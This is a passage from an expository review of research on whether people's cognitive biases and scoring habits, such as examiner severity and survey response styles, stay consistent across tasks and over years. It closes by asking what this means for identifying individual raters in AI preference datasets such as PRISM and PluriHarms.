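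Correcting for error therefore matters most when the tests are short. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman measured 17 biases in a nationally representative American panel for *We Are All Behavioural, More or Less* (2023). People's biases tended to be positively correlated, especially after adjusting for measurement error, and Stango and Zinman used the correlations to sort the biases into a smaller number of groups. These results are less discouraging than those of Aczel and colleagues. But a corrected correlation describes how underlying tendencies are related across a population, and does not make one person's score on a short test any less noisy.

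### Similar tasks produce a common factor

Whether researchers find a single factor also depends on which tasks they include. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle tested this in *Individual differences in decision-making* (2022) by adding four bias tasks to the six tests of the adult decision-making battery. They made sure that the scores were adequately reliable. The original six tests could reasonably form one score, but two factors fit better for all ten together. The researchers called these factors "mindware gaps" and "contaminated mindware". Mindware means the rules and knowledge that people reason with, and the first factor reflects missing knowledge while the second reflects harmful beliefs.

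Burgoyne and colleagues show how strongly the choice of tasks can matter. They tested 331 young adults from the Atlanta area, about half of whom had never been to college. One test measured the conjunction fallacy, which is rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In its best-known problem, people read a description of Linda that fits a feminist activist, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Another test measured base-rate neglect with stereotypes. For example, a person drawn at random from a sample of 996 women and 4 men is probably a woman, even if the person's description sounds like a man. The third was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true.

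| Pair of tests | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy and stereotypes | .49 | .87 |
| Conjunction fallacy and card selection | .29 | .43 |
| Stereotypes and card selection | .19 | .34 |

The two tests that pit a stereotype against a probability are closely related to each other and less closely related to the card test. Burgoyne and colleagues fitted a single factor with loadings of .86 for the conjunction fallacy, .57 for stereotypes and .33 for card selection. Multiplying these loadings in pairs gives .49, .28 and .19, almost exactly the observed correlations. But a model with three free loadings can match almost any three positive correlations, so this match is not evidence for a single factor. Burgoyne and colleagues conclude that the factor mainly reflects reasoning about probability.

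They had to leave out a fourth test, in which people estimated probabilities from problems much like the one about the virus. Those who did better on the other tests, including the intelligence tests, gave estimates further from the correct answer. The scoring may partly explain this. In a problem about skin cancer, the correct answer is 67 per cent and the typical error is to answer 99.5 per cent. A person who guesses 50 per cent is off by 17 points, while a person who understands the test's accuracy but forgets the base rate is off by 32.5.

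Stanovich and West had seen the same reversal in the 1990s. Their approach suggests another explanation. When the people who do best on other tasks don't give the supposedly correct answer, that answer may be wrong, or people may have understood the problem differently. Either way, someone's score for "base-rate neglect" can depend entirely on which of two tests they took.

### Numeracy and open-minded thinking

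The tests that correlate best with each other tend to have right answers that people can work out. Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, ran two studies of several well-known biases. In both, a single weak factor fit best, but it explained only a modest share of the variance. Its strongest correlates were numeracy and actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's beliefs. They conclude that the tasks have very little in common and that these two characteristics account for much of what the tasks share.

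Erceg and colleagues accept a weak single factor and Teovanović and colleagues reject a one-factor theory, but their positions differ less than they seem to. Weak positive correlations between biases can produce a single factor that explains little of the variation in bias scores. One researcher may report this result as a general factor, while another may report that most of each bias is specific to its task.

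The studies differ more in how strongly their scores relate to ability. The seven biases in Teovanović and colleagues' study had correlations below .25 with intelligence, the trick questions and measures of thinking style. Burgoyne and colleagues' rationality factor correlated at .54 with general intelligence and .49 with attention control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. These figures are higher partly because Burgoyne and colleagues compared factors, which are in theory free of measurement error. The tasks also measure different things. Teovanović and colleagues measured how far something irrelevant, such as an anchor or an outcome, shifted people's answers. Burgoyne and colleagues counted how many problems people solved, and solving problems about probability takes knowledge and effort as well as resistance to a tempting answer.

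Intelligence doesn't explain everything that Burgoyne and colleagues' three tests have in common. After the researchers removed the part shared with the intelligence tests, the three tests' loadings on a separate rationality factor fell only from .86, .57 and .33 to .73, .48 and .27. What remains could reflect a tendency to stop and think, knowledge of probability or, as Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge, the similar format of the questions.

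In the CART data, a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking predicted scores on many subtests about as well as the SAT (the American college admission test) did, and it predicted the total score better, according to Scattered Thoughts. This holds even for tests with mathematical answers. People who are willing to reconsider may be more likely to check their first answer, but education could also explain the link if it improves both reasoning scores and the answers people give about their own open-mindedness.

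It is also unclear what the questionnaire measures. Its 30 questions had an H of only .11 in the Dutch study, far too low for them to form one scale, and an earlier Dutch study reached the same conclusion. The questionnaire helps predict a total score but not who avoids myside bias, the bias it seems most relevant to.

### What a total score says about one bias

The CART's short version shows that a total score can depend very little on a particular bias. It omits the subtests for framing, anchoring, overconfidence and myside bias, yet its total correlates at .97 with the full total. Some of that correlation is unavoidable because the full total includes the short one. Even so, researchers could predict almost exactly how someone ranks on the full CART without testing any of those four biases.

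The results of Teovanović and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how well other biases predict a particular one. If every pair of their seven biases correlated at .20, the top of the range they found, a person's total on six of them would explain about 12 per cent of the variance in the seventh. A second test of the seventh bias, with a reliability of .70, would explain about 49 per cent. For the six adult tests of decision-making competence, which correlated at .16 on average, a total of five would explain about 8 per cent of the variance in the sixth. A developer who wants to know whether a rater anchors would therefore learn more, in less time, from many questions about anchoring than from dozens about other biases.

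Many of these scores also omit the direction of the error. The adult battery counts both overconfidence and underconfidence as mistakes, and its framing test takes the absolute difference between two answers. A low total might therefore belong to an overconfident rater or an underconfident one. To correct a rater's labels, a developer needs to know the direction and size of the rater's bias, and a count of errors on unrelated problems doesn't show either.

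A total score is more useful for choosing people. It can identify people who tend to reason well about numbers and evidence, which might help a developer who needs raters to check statistical claims. A numeracy test alone might do nearly as well. Stanovich's team kept the numeracy subtest in the short CART because it is informative for the little time it takes. Another shortened test, with only the probabilistic and scientific reasoning subtests, correlated at .79 with the total of all the other subtests.

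Even for this purpose, a high score shows what people can do when a question prompts them to think carefully. Scattered Thoughts objects that anyone with relevant training will recognise what most CART questions are testing, although the CART is meant to capture how people normally think. A rater who solves the virus problem in a test may still fail to notice that a long AI-written medical answer ignores how rare the disease is.

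## Studies that retest the same people months or years later

Few researchers have retested the same people for biases after a long gap. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, retested people on 25 biases after three years. They found no comparable earlier estimate for 21 of these biases.

### Twenty-five biases, three years apart

Stango and Zinman used an online panel that the research organisation RAND recruits to represent American adults. The first round began in November 2014, and 1,427 people answered about an hour of questions in two sittings. In October 2017 they sent out the same questions again, without saying they were repeats, and 845 people completed both sittings again. In an appendix, Stango and Zinman compare these 845 with everyone who finished the first round and find almost no differences on 38 characteristics. The figures below come from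 the 2020 working paper. A March 2024 version was in its second round of revisions for an economics journal, according to Dartmouth's *Working Papers*.

The questions covered 17 kinds of bias, eight of which can go in two directions, such as over- and underconfidence, making 25 biases in total. To measure loss aversion, for example, the researchers offered an imaginary gamble with an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, and then six rounds of the same gamble. Anyone who refused either offer counted as loss averse, because each round gains $15 on average. To measure forgetfulness, they offered a real $10 for a one-minute survey that would open the next day. Ninety-seven per cent planned to do it, but only 14 per cent of those people did.

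Across all the biases, the share of classifications that were "biased" barely changed, from 43 per cent in the first round to 42 per cent in the second. Individuals were fairly consistent too. On average, 73 per cent of people had the same classification for a given bias both times, ranging from 58 to 93 per cent across biases.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If 43 per cent of people show a bias in each round and the two rounds are unrelated, 51 per cent will have the same classification twice (.43² + .57²). For a bias that only 6 per cent of people show, the lowest share in the panel, chance gives 89 per cent. The 73 per cent should therefore be compared with a chance rate somewhere above 51 per cent. Ordinary survey answers change about as often as these classifications did. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* reports that about 25 per cent of respondents answer an identical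 two-option question differently the second time, compared with the 27 per cent whose classification changed here.

A classification also leaves out how strong the bias is, so Stango and Zinman ranked people on each bias in each round. The retest correlations averaged .33 and ranged from .02 to .59. At a correlation of .33, scores in 2014 explain about 11 per cent of the variance in scores in 2017.

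Some of the lowest figures probably reflect poor measurement. People who are present-biased about money demand more for waiting when the earlier payment is due today than when it is due in five weeks. The retest correlation for this bias was .04. In the first round, 26 per cent of people counted as present-biased, but only 3 per cent deviated from consistent choices by more than 20 percentage points. Most of the others were so close to consistent that a small random change could reclassify them. Many answers were also erratic, with 41 per cent of people saving less at least once when the return on saving was higher.

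### Compared with personality, intelligence and risk preference

Stango and Zinman set their results beside earlier retests and beside other characteristics, most of which they measured in the same people.

| Measure | Time between tests | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 biases | 3 years | .33 |
| Loss aversion | 3 years | .47 |
| Loss aversion, earlier study | 6 months | .40 |
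| Ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) | 3 years | .24 |
| Ambiguity aversion, earlier study | 6 months | .21 |
| Patience about money | 3 years | .29 |
| Risk aversion, choices between a safe and a risky job | 3 years | .38 |
| Risk aversion, self-description | 3 years | .59 |
| Four tests of cognitive skill | 3 years | .48 to .81 |
| Personality traits, meta-analysis | 3 years | About .6 |

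Biases are about as stable as patience and risk aversion inferred from people's choices, but only about half as stable as personality. Economists are used to low correlations between tests. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger retested about 1,400 people with real money at stake and described the individual correlations as "high by existing standards". Stango and Zinman put two of those correlations at .25 and .36.

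Biases may seem less stable than personality partly because researchers measure them differently. Personality questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, and people's descriptions of their own risk-taking were much more stable than their choices between jobs, although both are supposed to measure risk aversion. People may have a steadier picture of themselves than their choices justify.

For loss aversion and ambiguity aversion, the correlations in the table are slightly higher after three years than after six months. If people's biases drifted over the years, the correlations should be lower after the longer interval. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the inconsistency is noise that would appear however soon people retook the test.

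### Correcting for noise with other biases

Stango and Zinman try to remove that noise with instrumental variables. An instrument here is a measurement that is related to a person's true bias but not to the random error in their score. They use a person's other biases as instruments. To correct the figure for loss aversion, they proceed roughly as follows:

1. Predict each person's 2017 loss aversion from that person's other biases in 2017. If errors on different tasks are unrelated, the prediction leaves out the random error in the loss-aversion answers.
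2. Measure how strongly the predicted values are related to loss aversion in 2014.
3. Repeat this in the other direction, with the 2014 biases as instruments, and combine the two.
4. Convert the resulting slope into a correlation, using the spread of scores in each round.

With one instrument and the same spread of scores in both years, the calculation reduces to a ratio:

corrected correlation = covariance of the instrument with the 2014 score / covariance of the instrument with the 2017 score

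Here the instrument is another bias measured in 2017, perhaps ambiguity aversion. If its covariance with loss aversion is .20 when both are measured in the same year and .16 when they are measured three years apart, the corrected correlation is .16/.20, or .80. Extra noise in the loss-aversion scores would lower the ordinary retest correlation but not change this ratio, because noise unrelated to the instrument adds nothing to either covariance.

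After correction, the average across the 25 biases rises from .33 to about .80. For 14 of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes 1, the value that would mean people's rank order did not change at all in three years. Biases about the timing of rewards were less stable than most. If .80 is right for a typical bias, about 41 per cent of the variance in its scores (.33/.80) reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise.

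### Shared and specific parts of a bias

The .80 need not apply to a bias as a whole, however. Suppose that a person's true loss aversion is the sum of a part shared with other biases and a part specific to loss aversion:

score = shared part + specific part + noise

The instruments are other biases, so by definition they are related only to the shared part. Let *V* be the variance of the shared part, *s* its correlation over three years, and *c* the strength of its link with the instrument. The instrument's covariance is *cV* with the 2017 score and *csV* with the 2014 score. Dividing the second by the first gives *s*. This removes both the specific part and the noise, so the corrected figure measures the stability of the shared part alone.

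The ordinary retest correlation does include the specific part:

retest correlation = (shared variance × its stability + specific variance × its stability) / total variance

Three invented cases show how much Stango and Zinman's two averages leave undetermined. In each case, the total variance is 100, the shared part has a variance of 20 and a stability of .80, and the retest correlation is .33, so all three would reproduce both averages.

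| Specific variance | Noise variance | Stability of specific part | Stability of whole bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | .85 | .83 |
| 50 | 30 | .34 | .47 |
| 80 | 0 | .21 | .33 |

In the first case, loss aversion is a lasting trait that a short test measures badly, and in the last, the test measures it perfectly and people change. A test without noise is implausible, especially given that 14 per cent of people accepted the single gamble but refused six rounds of it. The middle case is plausible because even reliable scores for different biases correlate only weakly, which suggests that the part specific to one bias is often larger than the part it shares with others.

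A second set of loss-aversion questions in each round would help settle the matter. The answers would be related to both parts of the bias, so using them as the instrument would make the correction give the stability of the whole bias. Stango and Zinman recommend collecting several measures of the same bias as well as measures of several biases.

### Is the corrected figure too high?

Stango and Zinman argue that their estimate is, if anything, too low. Their main worry is that errors on different tasks may be related, for instance because someone was tired throughout a sitting in 2017. This would raise the instrument's covariance with the 2017 score but not with the 2014 score, which would increase the ratio's denominator and lower the corrected correlation.

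They tested this by adding instruments they had good reason to distrust, mostly because these came from the same questions as the bias under study. The corrected correlation fell substantially in four of six cases. For two measures of inconsistent choice, it dropped from .97 to .45 and from 1.01 to .53. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the 1.01 shows how imprecise single estimates are. The estimates with the widest margins of error tended to be the lowest, which is consistent with weak instruments lowering the estimates.

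They also checked whether different instruments produce compatible results, and found significant disagreement for only a few biases. This is reassuring about the shared part but has no bearing on the specific part, because instruments that all reflect the shared part should produce similar estimates of its stability, however unstable the specific part is.

The argument about tiredness holds for temporary errors but not for lasting habits. If some people answer carelessly in both 2014 and 2017, the corrected correlation will partly measure how stable carelessness is. Stango and Zinman checked response quality by dropping the 620 people who gave any inconsistent answer, and the average uncorrected correlation rose by only .02. This shows that careless answers do little to lower the uncorrected correlation, but it doesn't test whether they raise the corrected one.

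Ability is another possible source of the shared part. Stango and Zinman tried to predict each bias from cognitive skills, personality, patience, risk aversion and demographics. After adjustment for the number of predictors, these explained an average of 6 per cent of the variance in people's ranks. They conclude that the stability of biases does not merely reflect the stability of intelligence or personality. This seems right for a bias as a whole but is less certain for the shared part, because if that part made up 20 per cent of the variance, 6 per cent would be nearly a third of it.

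Such corrections can mislead. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, show that instrumental variables can give biased results when the predictor is a trait that can't be observed directly, sometimes more biased than no correction at all. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, argues that a different correction may have made people's media habits look more stable than they are. Neither paper studies cognitive biases, but both are reasons to treat .80 as dependent on its assumptions.

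Stango and Zinman also looked for signs that people's biases really change. If money troubles or family upheavals altered biases, people with steadier lives should have steadier biases. But panel members whose finances, households and life satisfaction had changed little were no more consistent than the rest. This counts against the last of the three invented cases, in which people change, although biases could still change for reasons the survey didn't cover.

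### From age 19 to age 30

In the longest follow-up, Parker and colleagues tested the decision-making competence of 146 people at 19, using the youth battery, and again at 30, using the adult battery. The participants came from a study of drug abuse that had recruited them as children, some because their fathers had a history of substance-use disorders. Participants' total scores at the two ages correlated at .50, and at .33 after the researchers controlled for two measures of cognitive ability.

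Most single tasks had much lower correlations between the two ages than the total did. The table also gives each task's alpha at both ages and the correlation after Spearman's correction for unreliability. The alphas at 19 come from the larger group of 416 people who joined the study's youth testing later.

| Task | Retest correlation | Alpha at 19 | Alpha at 30 | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
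| Applying decision rules | .55 | .58 | .67 | .88 |
| Knowledge of social norms | .29 | .68 | .57 | .47 |
| Resisting sunk costs | .18 | .13 | .55 | .67 |
| Resisting framing | .17 | .19 | .70 | .47 |
| Consistency in judging risks | .07 | .45 | .65 | .13 |
| Over- and underconfidence | −.03 | .76 | .80 | −.04 |

The most stable task barely tests bias. People read a rule, such as choosing the Blu-ray player with the highest average rating, and apply it to a table of products. Without this task, the correlation between the total scores falls from .50 to .35, so the .50 is better evidence of a lasting skill at careful reasoning than of lasting biases.

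The youth tests of framing and sunk costs were too short to show much. With 146 people, the observed correlation of .18 for sunk costs has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about .02 to .33. Dividing by the test's very low reliability widens that interval to a range from below .10 to above 1.

Overconfidence is the more troubling case, because its scores had alphas of at least .76 at both ages. Even the top of the confidence interval, after correction, is only about .17, while Stango and Zinman's corrected correlations for two confidence biases were .95 and .63. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since the competence batteries count both overconfidence and underconfidence as errors. The questions also changed, from statements about general knowledge, drugs, alcohol and sexual health at 19 to statements based on advice books about subjects such as money and health at 30. Stango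 and Zinman's panel members answered identical questions both times. A change of subject could have changed people's ranking even if each person's overconfidence about any one subject had stayed the same, and the follow-up can't separate this from the effect of eleven years.

Because the two batteries differ, Parker and colleagues could compare people's ranks but could not tell whether the group had improved. *Decision-making Competence in Older Adults* (Del Missier, Hansson and colleagues, 2020) followed people aged 60 to 85 for five years and compared the group's average scores. Resistance to framing declined slightly, while skill at applying decision rules did not. A correction for framing would therefore slowly go out of date in this age group.

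### The same question twice

When researchers repeat the same questions, anything lasting that affects a person's answers adds to the measured stability of those answers. A rich person may accept a gamble that could lose them $50 in both 2014 and 2017 because $50 means little to them. Their score would be stable, but it would not predict whether they would take a similar gamble with their health.

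The panel does contain one bias measured in two domains. Stango and Zinman asked about present bias with snacks as well as money, because earlier research had found that the same person can discount the two differently. More people were future-biased (36 per cent) than present-biased (26 per cent) with money, but present bias was more common with snacks. Fifteen per cent planned to eat healthily in five weeks but wanted the treat now, while 7 per cent did the opposite.

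Researchers could test whether individuals carry the bias from one domain to the other by correlating their 2014 scores for snacks with their 2017 scores for money, then comparing the result with the retest correlation within each domain. But the retest correlation for money is only .04, so a low correlation between snacks and money would be weak evidence that a person's bias differs between the two. Loss aversion, with a retest correlation of .47, would be a better candidate if researchers added gambles over something other than money, such as free time.

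## Raters in examinations, workplaces and surveys

Psychologists who study anchoring or framing rarely collect more than a few dozen answers from each person. Examiners, managers and survey respondents leave longer records, sometimes hundreds of scores over several years. Researchers can use these records to check whether people keep the same scoring habits when they judge new material.

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower or higher scores than others for the same work. Halo is the tendency to let one impression affect every score. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* gives the example of an examiner whose view of a student's communication affects the marks for everything else. Survey researchers study response styles, which are preferences for certain answers whatever the question. Examples include extreme responding (choosing the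 ends of the scale) and acquiescence (agreeing with statements regardless of content).

Researchers measure severity against other raters, not against the truth. If all examiners are too lenient by the same amount, none of them will look lenient.

### Strict and lenient examiners

An examiner who gives low marks may be strict or may have seen weak candidates. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, could separate these explanations in a clinical examination that doctors take to join the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. At each station, such as a heart examination or a difficult conversation, two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and mark independently, from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass). The data covered nine sittings, with 1,259 examiners, 10,145 candidates and 142,030 marks.

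When examiners A and B work together, the gap between their marks shows which of them is stricter. If B later works with C, researchers can place A and C on the same scale even though those two never worked together. To compare all the examiners, researchers need such chains to connect everyone. McManus and colleagues found that the last two sittings alone left the examiners in 19 unconnected groups, but every set of three sittings they tried was connected.

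They estimated severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of Georg Rasch and treats each mark as the result of several separate influences:

log odds of a mark rather than the one below it = candidate's ability − station's difficulty − difficulty of reaching that mark − examiner's severity

This model has a term for the rater, which the basic Bradley–Terry formula for preference labels lacks. Developers can add a similar term to a reward model. The examiners' severities had a standard deviation of 0.33 on the log-odds scale. If an average examiner would pass a borderline candidate half the time, an examiner one standard deviation stricter would pass the candidate 42 per cent of the time, and an examiner one standard deviation more lenient would do so 58 per cent of the time.

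In the physicians' examination, examiners' severity accounted for 12 per cent of the systematic variance in marks, differences between candidates for 87 per cent and differences between stations for 1 per cent. Adjusting the marks for severity would have changed the result for about 4 per cent of candidates. The effect was this small partly because each candidate received fourteen marks from ten examiners, so the effects of strict and lenient examiners tended to cancel out. By contrast, *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a test of communication skills in which severity accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in scores and students' ability for only 10 per cent.

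To see whether severity lasts, McManus and colleagues estimated it separately for the first four sittings and the next five, which had different candidates and different pairs of examiners. Among the 749 examiners who took part in both periods, the two estimates correlated at .46. The correlation was .41 for examiners who had seen 50 to 99 candidates in total, .53 for those who had seen 100 to 199 and .60 for those who had seen 200 or more. This rise suggests much of the inconsistency among less experienced examiners was noise.

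The busiest examiners were less consistent when the researchers compared the first three sittings with the last three, at least a year later. Their severity in the two periods correlated at .40. The estimates had reliabilities of .63 and .61 across all examiners, so Spearman's correction raises the correlation to about .65. The true figure is probably lower, because the busiest examiners' severity is measured more precisely than average. These numbers allow for real change over a year or two, although McManus and colleagues call severity stable "within the limits of measurement".

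Some judges stay about equally severe for years, while others change. *A Longitudinal Study of Judge Leniency* (Lunz) followed 57 judges who marked practical work in histology (the preparation and study of tissue samples) over ten years. On a scale from 0 (most lenient) to 100 (most severe), one judge averaged 64 and another 27, and each stayed within 20 points of their own average across 13 sittings. Another judge missed four sittings in a row and came back about as strict as before. Two judges both averaged 43, but one hardly varied after the first few sittings while the other moved up and down. Two more drifted from fairly severe to fairly lenient, so a correction based on their early years would have been wrong.

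### Managers who rate their staff

Managers usually rate their own staff without a second rater, so it is harder to tell a lenient manager from one with a good team. Vance, Winne and Wright (1983) were able to separate the two in *A Longitudinal Examination of Rater and Ratee Effects in Performance Ratings*. About 90 supervisors in a city police department rated some 350 officers five times in three and a half years, and the researchers could hold either the supervisors or the officers constant from one occasion to the next. They attribute the consistent differences in average ratings mainly to the supervisors and partly to the officers. Consistent differences in halo also came from the supervisors.

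*Stability of Rater Leniency* (Kane, Bernardin and colleagues, 1995) found leniency to be a "relatively stable response tendency" in all three real appraisal settings it examined. This may be partly because some people dislike giving bad news. In *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort*, 178 business students rated their group members on three projects. Their leniency was stable, and a questionnaire about their discomfort with appraising others helped predict it. If discomfort is the cause, such leniency might disappear when people rate a machine's output, because a machine has no feelings to hurt.

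### Answering styles in surveys

People who agree with the same statements in two surveys may simply have kept their opinions. For this reason, the psychologist Leonard Rorer dismissed response styles as a myth in 1965. To rule this out, researchers need to use new, unrelated statements in the second survey.

*The Stability of Individual Response Styles* (Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert, 2010) concludes that response styles have an important stable component, based on two online questionnaires that the same people answered a year apart and that had no statements in common. *Response Styles in Consumer Research* (Weijters, 2006) gives detailed figures for a similar study, in which 604 Belgians rated 52 statements from 1 to 7 and, a year later, 112 new ones. Weijters drew the statements at random from many questionnaires and scored extreme responding as the share of answers that were 1 or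 7.

Weijters split each style into a part that lasted and a part specific to one occasion. The lasting part made up 58 per cent of the variance in extreme responding, 57 per cent in choosing the midpoint, 49 per cent in agreeing and 44 per cent in disagreeing. A lasting share of 58 per cent roughly equals a correlation of .58 between the two years, after correcting for measurement error. Age, sex and education explained less than 10 per cent of the lasting differences in any style, so demographic data would be a poor substitute for a rater's own answers.

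Two other studies cover longer periods. In *Time Stability of Acquiescence as Estimated by Manifest and Latent Approaches*, Havan, Kohút and Halama (2022) gave 443 Slovak adults the same personality questionnaire twice, almost two years apart. Half its statements describe the opposite of the trait, so someone who agrees with everything contradicts themselves. In *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years*, Wetzel, Ludtke and colleagues (2016) drew random sets of statements from a large German panel survey.

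| Study | Habit | Time apart | Material | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McManus and colleagues | Severity, examiners with 200 or more candidates | First four sittings and next five | New candidates | .60 |
| Havan and colleagues | Agreeing | Almost 2 years | Same statements | .50 to .55 |
| Weijters | Agreeing | 1 year | New statements | .49 |
| Weijters | Extreme responding | 1 year | New statements | .58 |
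| Wetzel and colleagues | Agreeing and extreme responding | 8 years | Random sets from one pool | .49 to .59 |

The .60 for severity and the .50 for agreeing are ordinary correlations, while the other figures come from models that remove measurement error. All are below Stango and Zinman's corrected figure of .80 for biases, but that figure came from identical questions. Weijters changed all the statements and still found that about half the variance lasted.

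Response styles also carry over between topics, though not completely. In *Consistency of extreme response style and non-extreme response style across traits*, Wetzel, Carstensen and Böhnke (2013) used attitude scales from PISA (an international survey of school students) and a German personality questionnaire. For each scale, they sorted people into those who favoured extreme answers and those who avoided them. Most people fell into the same group across scales. However, researchers who compared statements about shopping, relationships and politics found that extreme responding is also partly specific to each domain.

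### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Raters with the same average severity can still disagree about almost every case. *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book they wrote with Kahneman, divides variation in judgements into three kinds. Level noise is the difference between raters' average scores. Pattern noise arises when raters respond differently to particular cases, as when a generally tough judge goes easy on young offenders. Occasion noise arises when one person judges the same case differently from one day to another, perhaps because of tiredness or mood.

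As an invented example, suppose that judges on average give six years for the cases in a study and eight years for one particular robbery. Judge A's average is seven years, one above the norm, so we would expect nine for the robbery. In fact she usually gives eleven, and today she gives twelve:

12 years = 8 (average for this robbery) + 1 (level) + 2 (pattern) + 1 (occasion)

If each judge sees each case only once, researchers can't separate the two years of variation due to pattern from the one year due to occasion. The Rasch model estimates only each examiner's overall severity. An examiner who is strict on heart examinations and lenient on difficult conversations would get a single severity estimate near the middle, and a correction based on it would be wrong for both.

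The best-known data on sentencing come from Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021) quotes an essay by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that describes how 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 short case descriptions. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. This gap combines all three kinds of noise.

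Level noise in real sentences looks smaller. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared the average sentences of federal judges with similar caseloads. In 1986–87, two typical judges' averages differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. The contrast fits Sibony and Sunstein's view that pattern noise is often the largest kind, but the use of invented cases may explain part of the contrast. A doctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge objects that busy judges may pay little attention to a hypothetical crime, in which case inattention would look like real disagreement in such studies.

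Level noise corresponds to the person part of the variance in generalizability theory. Pattern noise includes the person-by-domain part, but also a rater's reactions to single cases, which don't generalize. A developer could use a rater's stable pattern only after finding out which features of the work produce it.

### What rater training changes

In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and then had them rate videotaped people. Error training warns raters about habits such as halo and leniency. Accuracy training teaches them what to look for on each aspect of performance. Error training reduced halo but changed neither leniency nor accuracy, while accuracy training reduced leniency and made the ratings more accurate. People who received both were less accurate than those who received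 accuracy training alone.

Less halo does not necessarily mean better ratings. Someone who is good at one part of a job may really be good at the others, and a rater who spreads out that person's scores to avoid halo can introduce new errors. The experiment compared group averages, so it doesn't show whether the most lenient raters before training were still the most lenient afterwards.

The physicians' examination is better evidence of what persists. The Royal Colleges select, train and monitor their examiners, but differences in their severity still accounted for 12 per cent of the systematic variance and partly carried over from one period to the next. Firm rules can also narrow such differences without removing them. Anderson and colleagues found that the gap between two typical judges fell from 17 to 11 per cent after federal sentencing guidelines took effect.

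McManus and colleagues advise against telling examiners that they are strict or lenient, because examiners who try to compensate become less predictable, and statistical correction works best when an examiner's strictness stays constant. They suggest pairing strict examiners with lenient ones instead, which would balance the marks without any adjustment. This advice makes sense if the aim is fairness between candidates, but neither pairing nor statistical correction would help if all the examiners shared the same wrong standard.

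### Why scoring habits are easier to measure

Researchers know more about the persistence of severity and response styles than of anchoring or framing, although a single mark reveals very little about the examiner. The standard error of an examiner's estimated severity is about 0.19 after 50 candidates and 0.09 after 200. Given how much examiners differ, these errors imply reliabilities of about .68 and .90. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two single marks would correlate at only about .04 as measures of severity, compared with .126 for two anchoring questions.

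Severity is easier to measure than framing or anchoring bias because marks are plentiful. The average examiner in the study had seen 113 candidates, and every mark added to the estimate without extra testing. A framing or anchoring score needs a specially designed comparison, whereas severity can be estimated as long as other people have marked some of the same work or chains of shared work connect the raters.

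Severity scores are also easier to interpret than anchoring scores, which a person's knowledge of the subject can distort. When two examiners watch the same candidate with the same patient and one keeps giving lower marks, differences between candidates or patients can't explain the gap. McManus and colleagues warn, however, that their model leaves out examiners' reactions to particular candidates and stations, which probably makes its reliabilities too high.

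The evidence on whether severity is stable across domains is weaker than the evidence for response styles. The examiners marked new candidates, but always in the same examination, and the police supervisors always rated police work. These studies therefore don't show whether a strict examiner would also be strict about essays or computer code.

Severity also matters less when raters compare responses than when they score them, because a rater who takes a point off everything lowers both scores equally and still prefers the same response. Differences in the pattern of raters' judgments, rather than their overall level, still matter. For example, a rater who is unusually impressed by confident wording will choose differently from other raters.

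## Individual raters in AI preference datasets

To find out whether a rater has a lasting preference for long answers or confident wording, a researcher needs to know which labels came from that rater. The rater must also judge several kinds of material, and judge some items twice so that the researcher can tell habit from chance. Examination boards keep some of these records, but developers of AI preference datasets rarely do.

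According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a typical dataset contains prompts, responses, labels and often timestamps. It may not include rater IDs, and it usually doesn't record what each rater had judged before. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice. Perhaps for this reason, researchers rarely compute the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability, for preference ratings, as *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) points out.

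If a dataset doesn't record which rater made each judgment, a mild preference for length that all raters share looks the same as a stronger one that only half of them have.

### PRISM and PluriHarms

Two public datasets identify each rater by a code. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 and asked each of them to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it. In later turns, the person rated pairs of answers from the model they had scored highest. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not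 distort the ratings.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about how to traffic children.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 100 people in the United States |
| What they rate | Answers from 21 language models | Prompts |
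| Source of the prompts | The raters themselves | An AI model |
| Material per rater | About six conversations | 150 prompts |
| Same items for every rater | No | Yes |
| Planned repeats | None | None |

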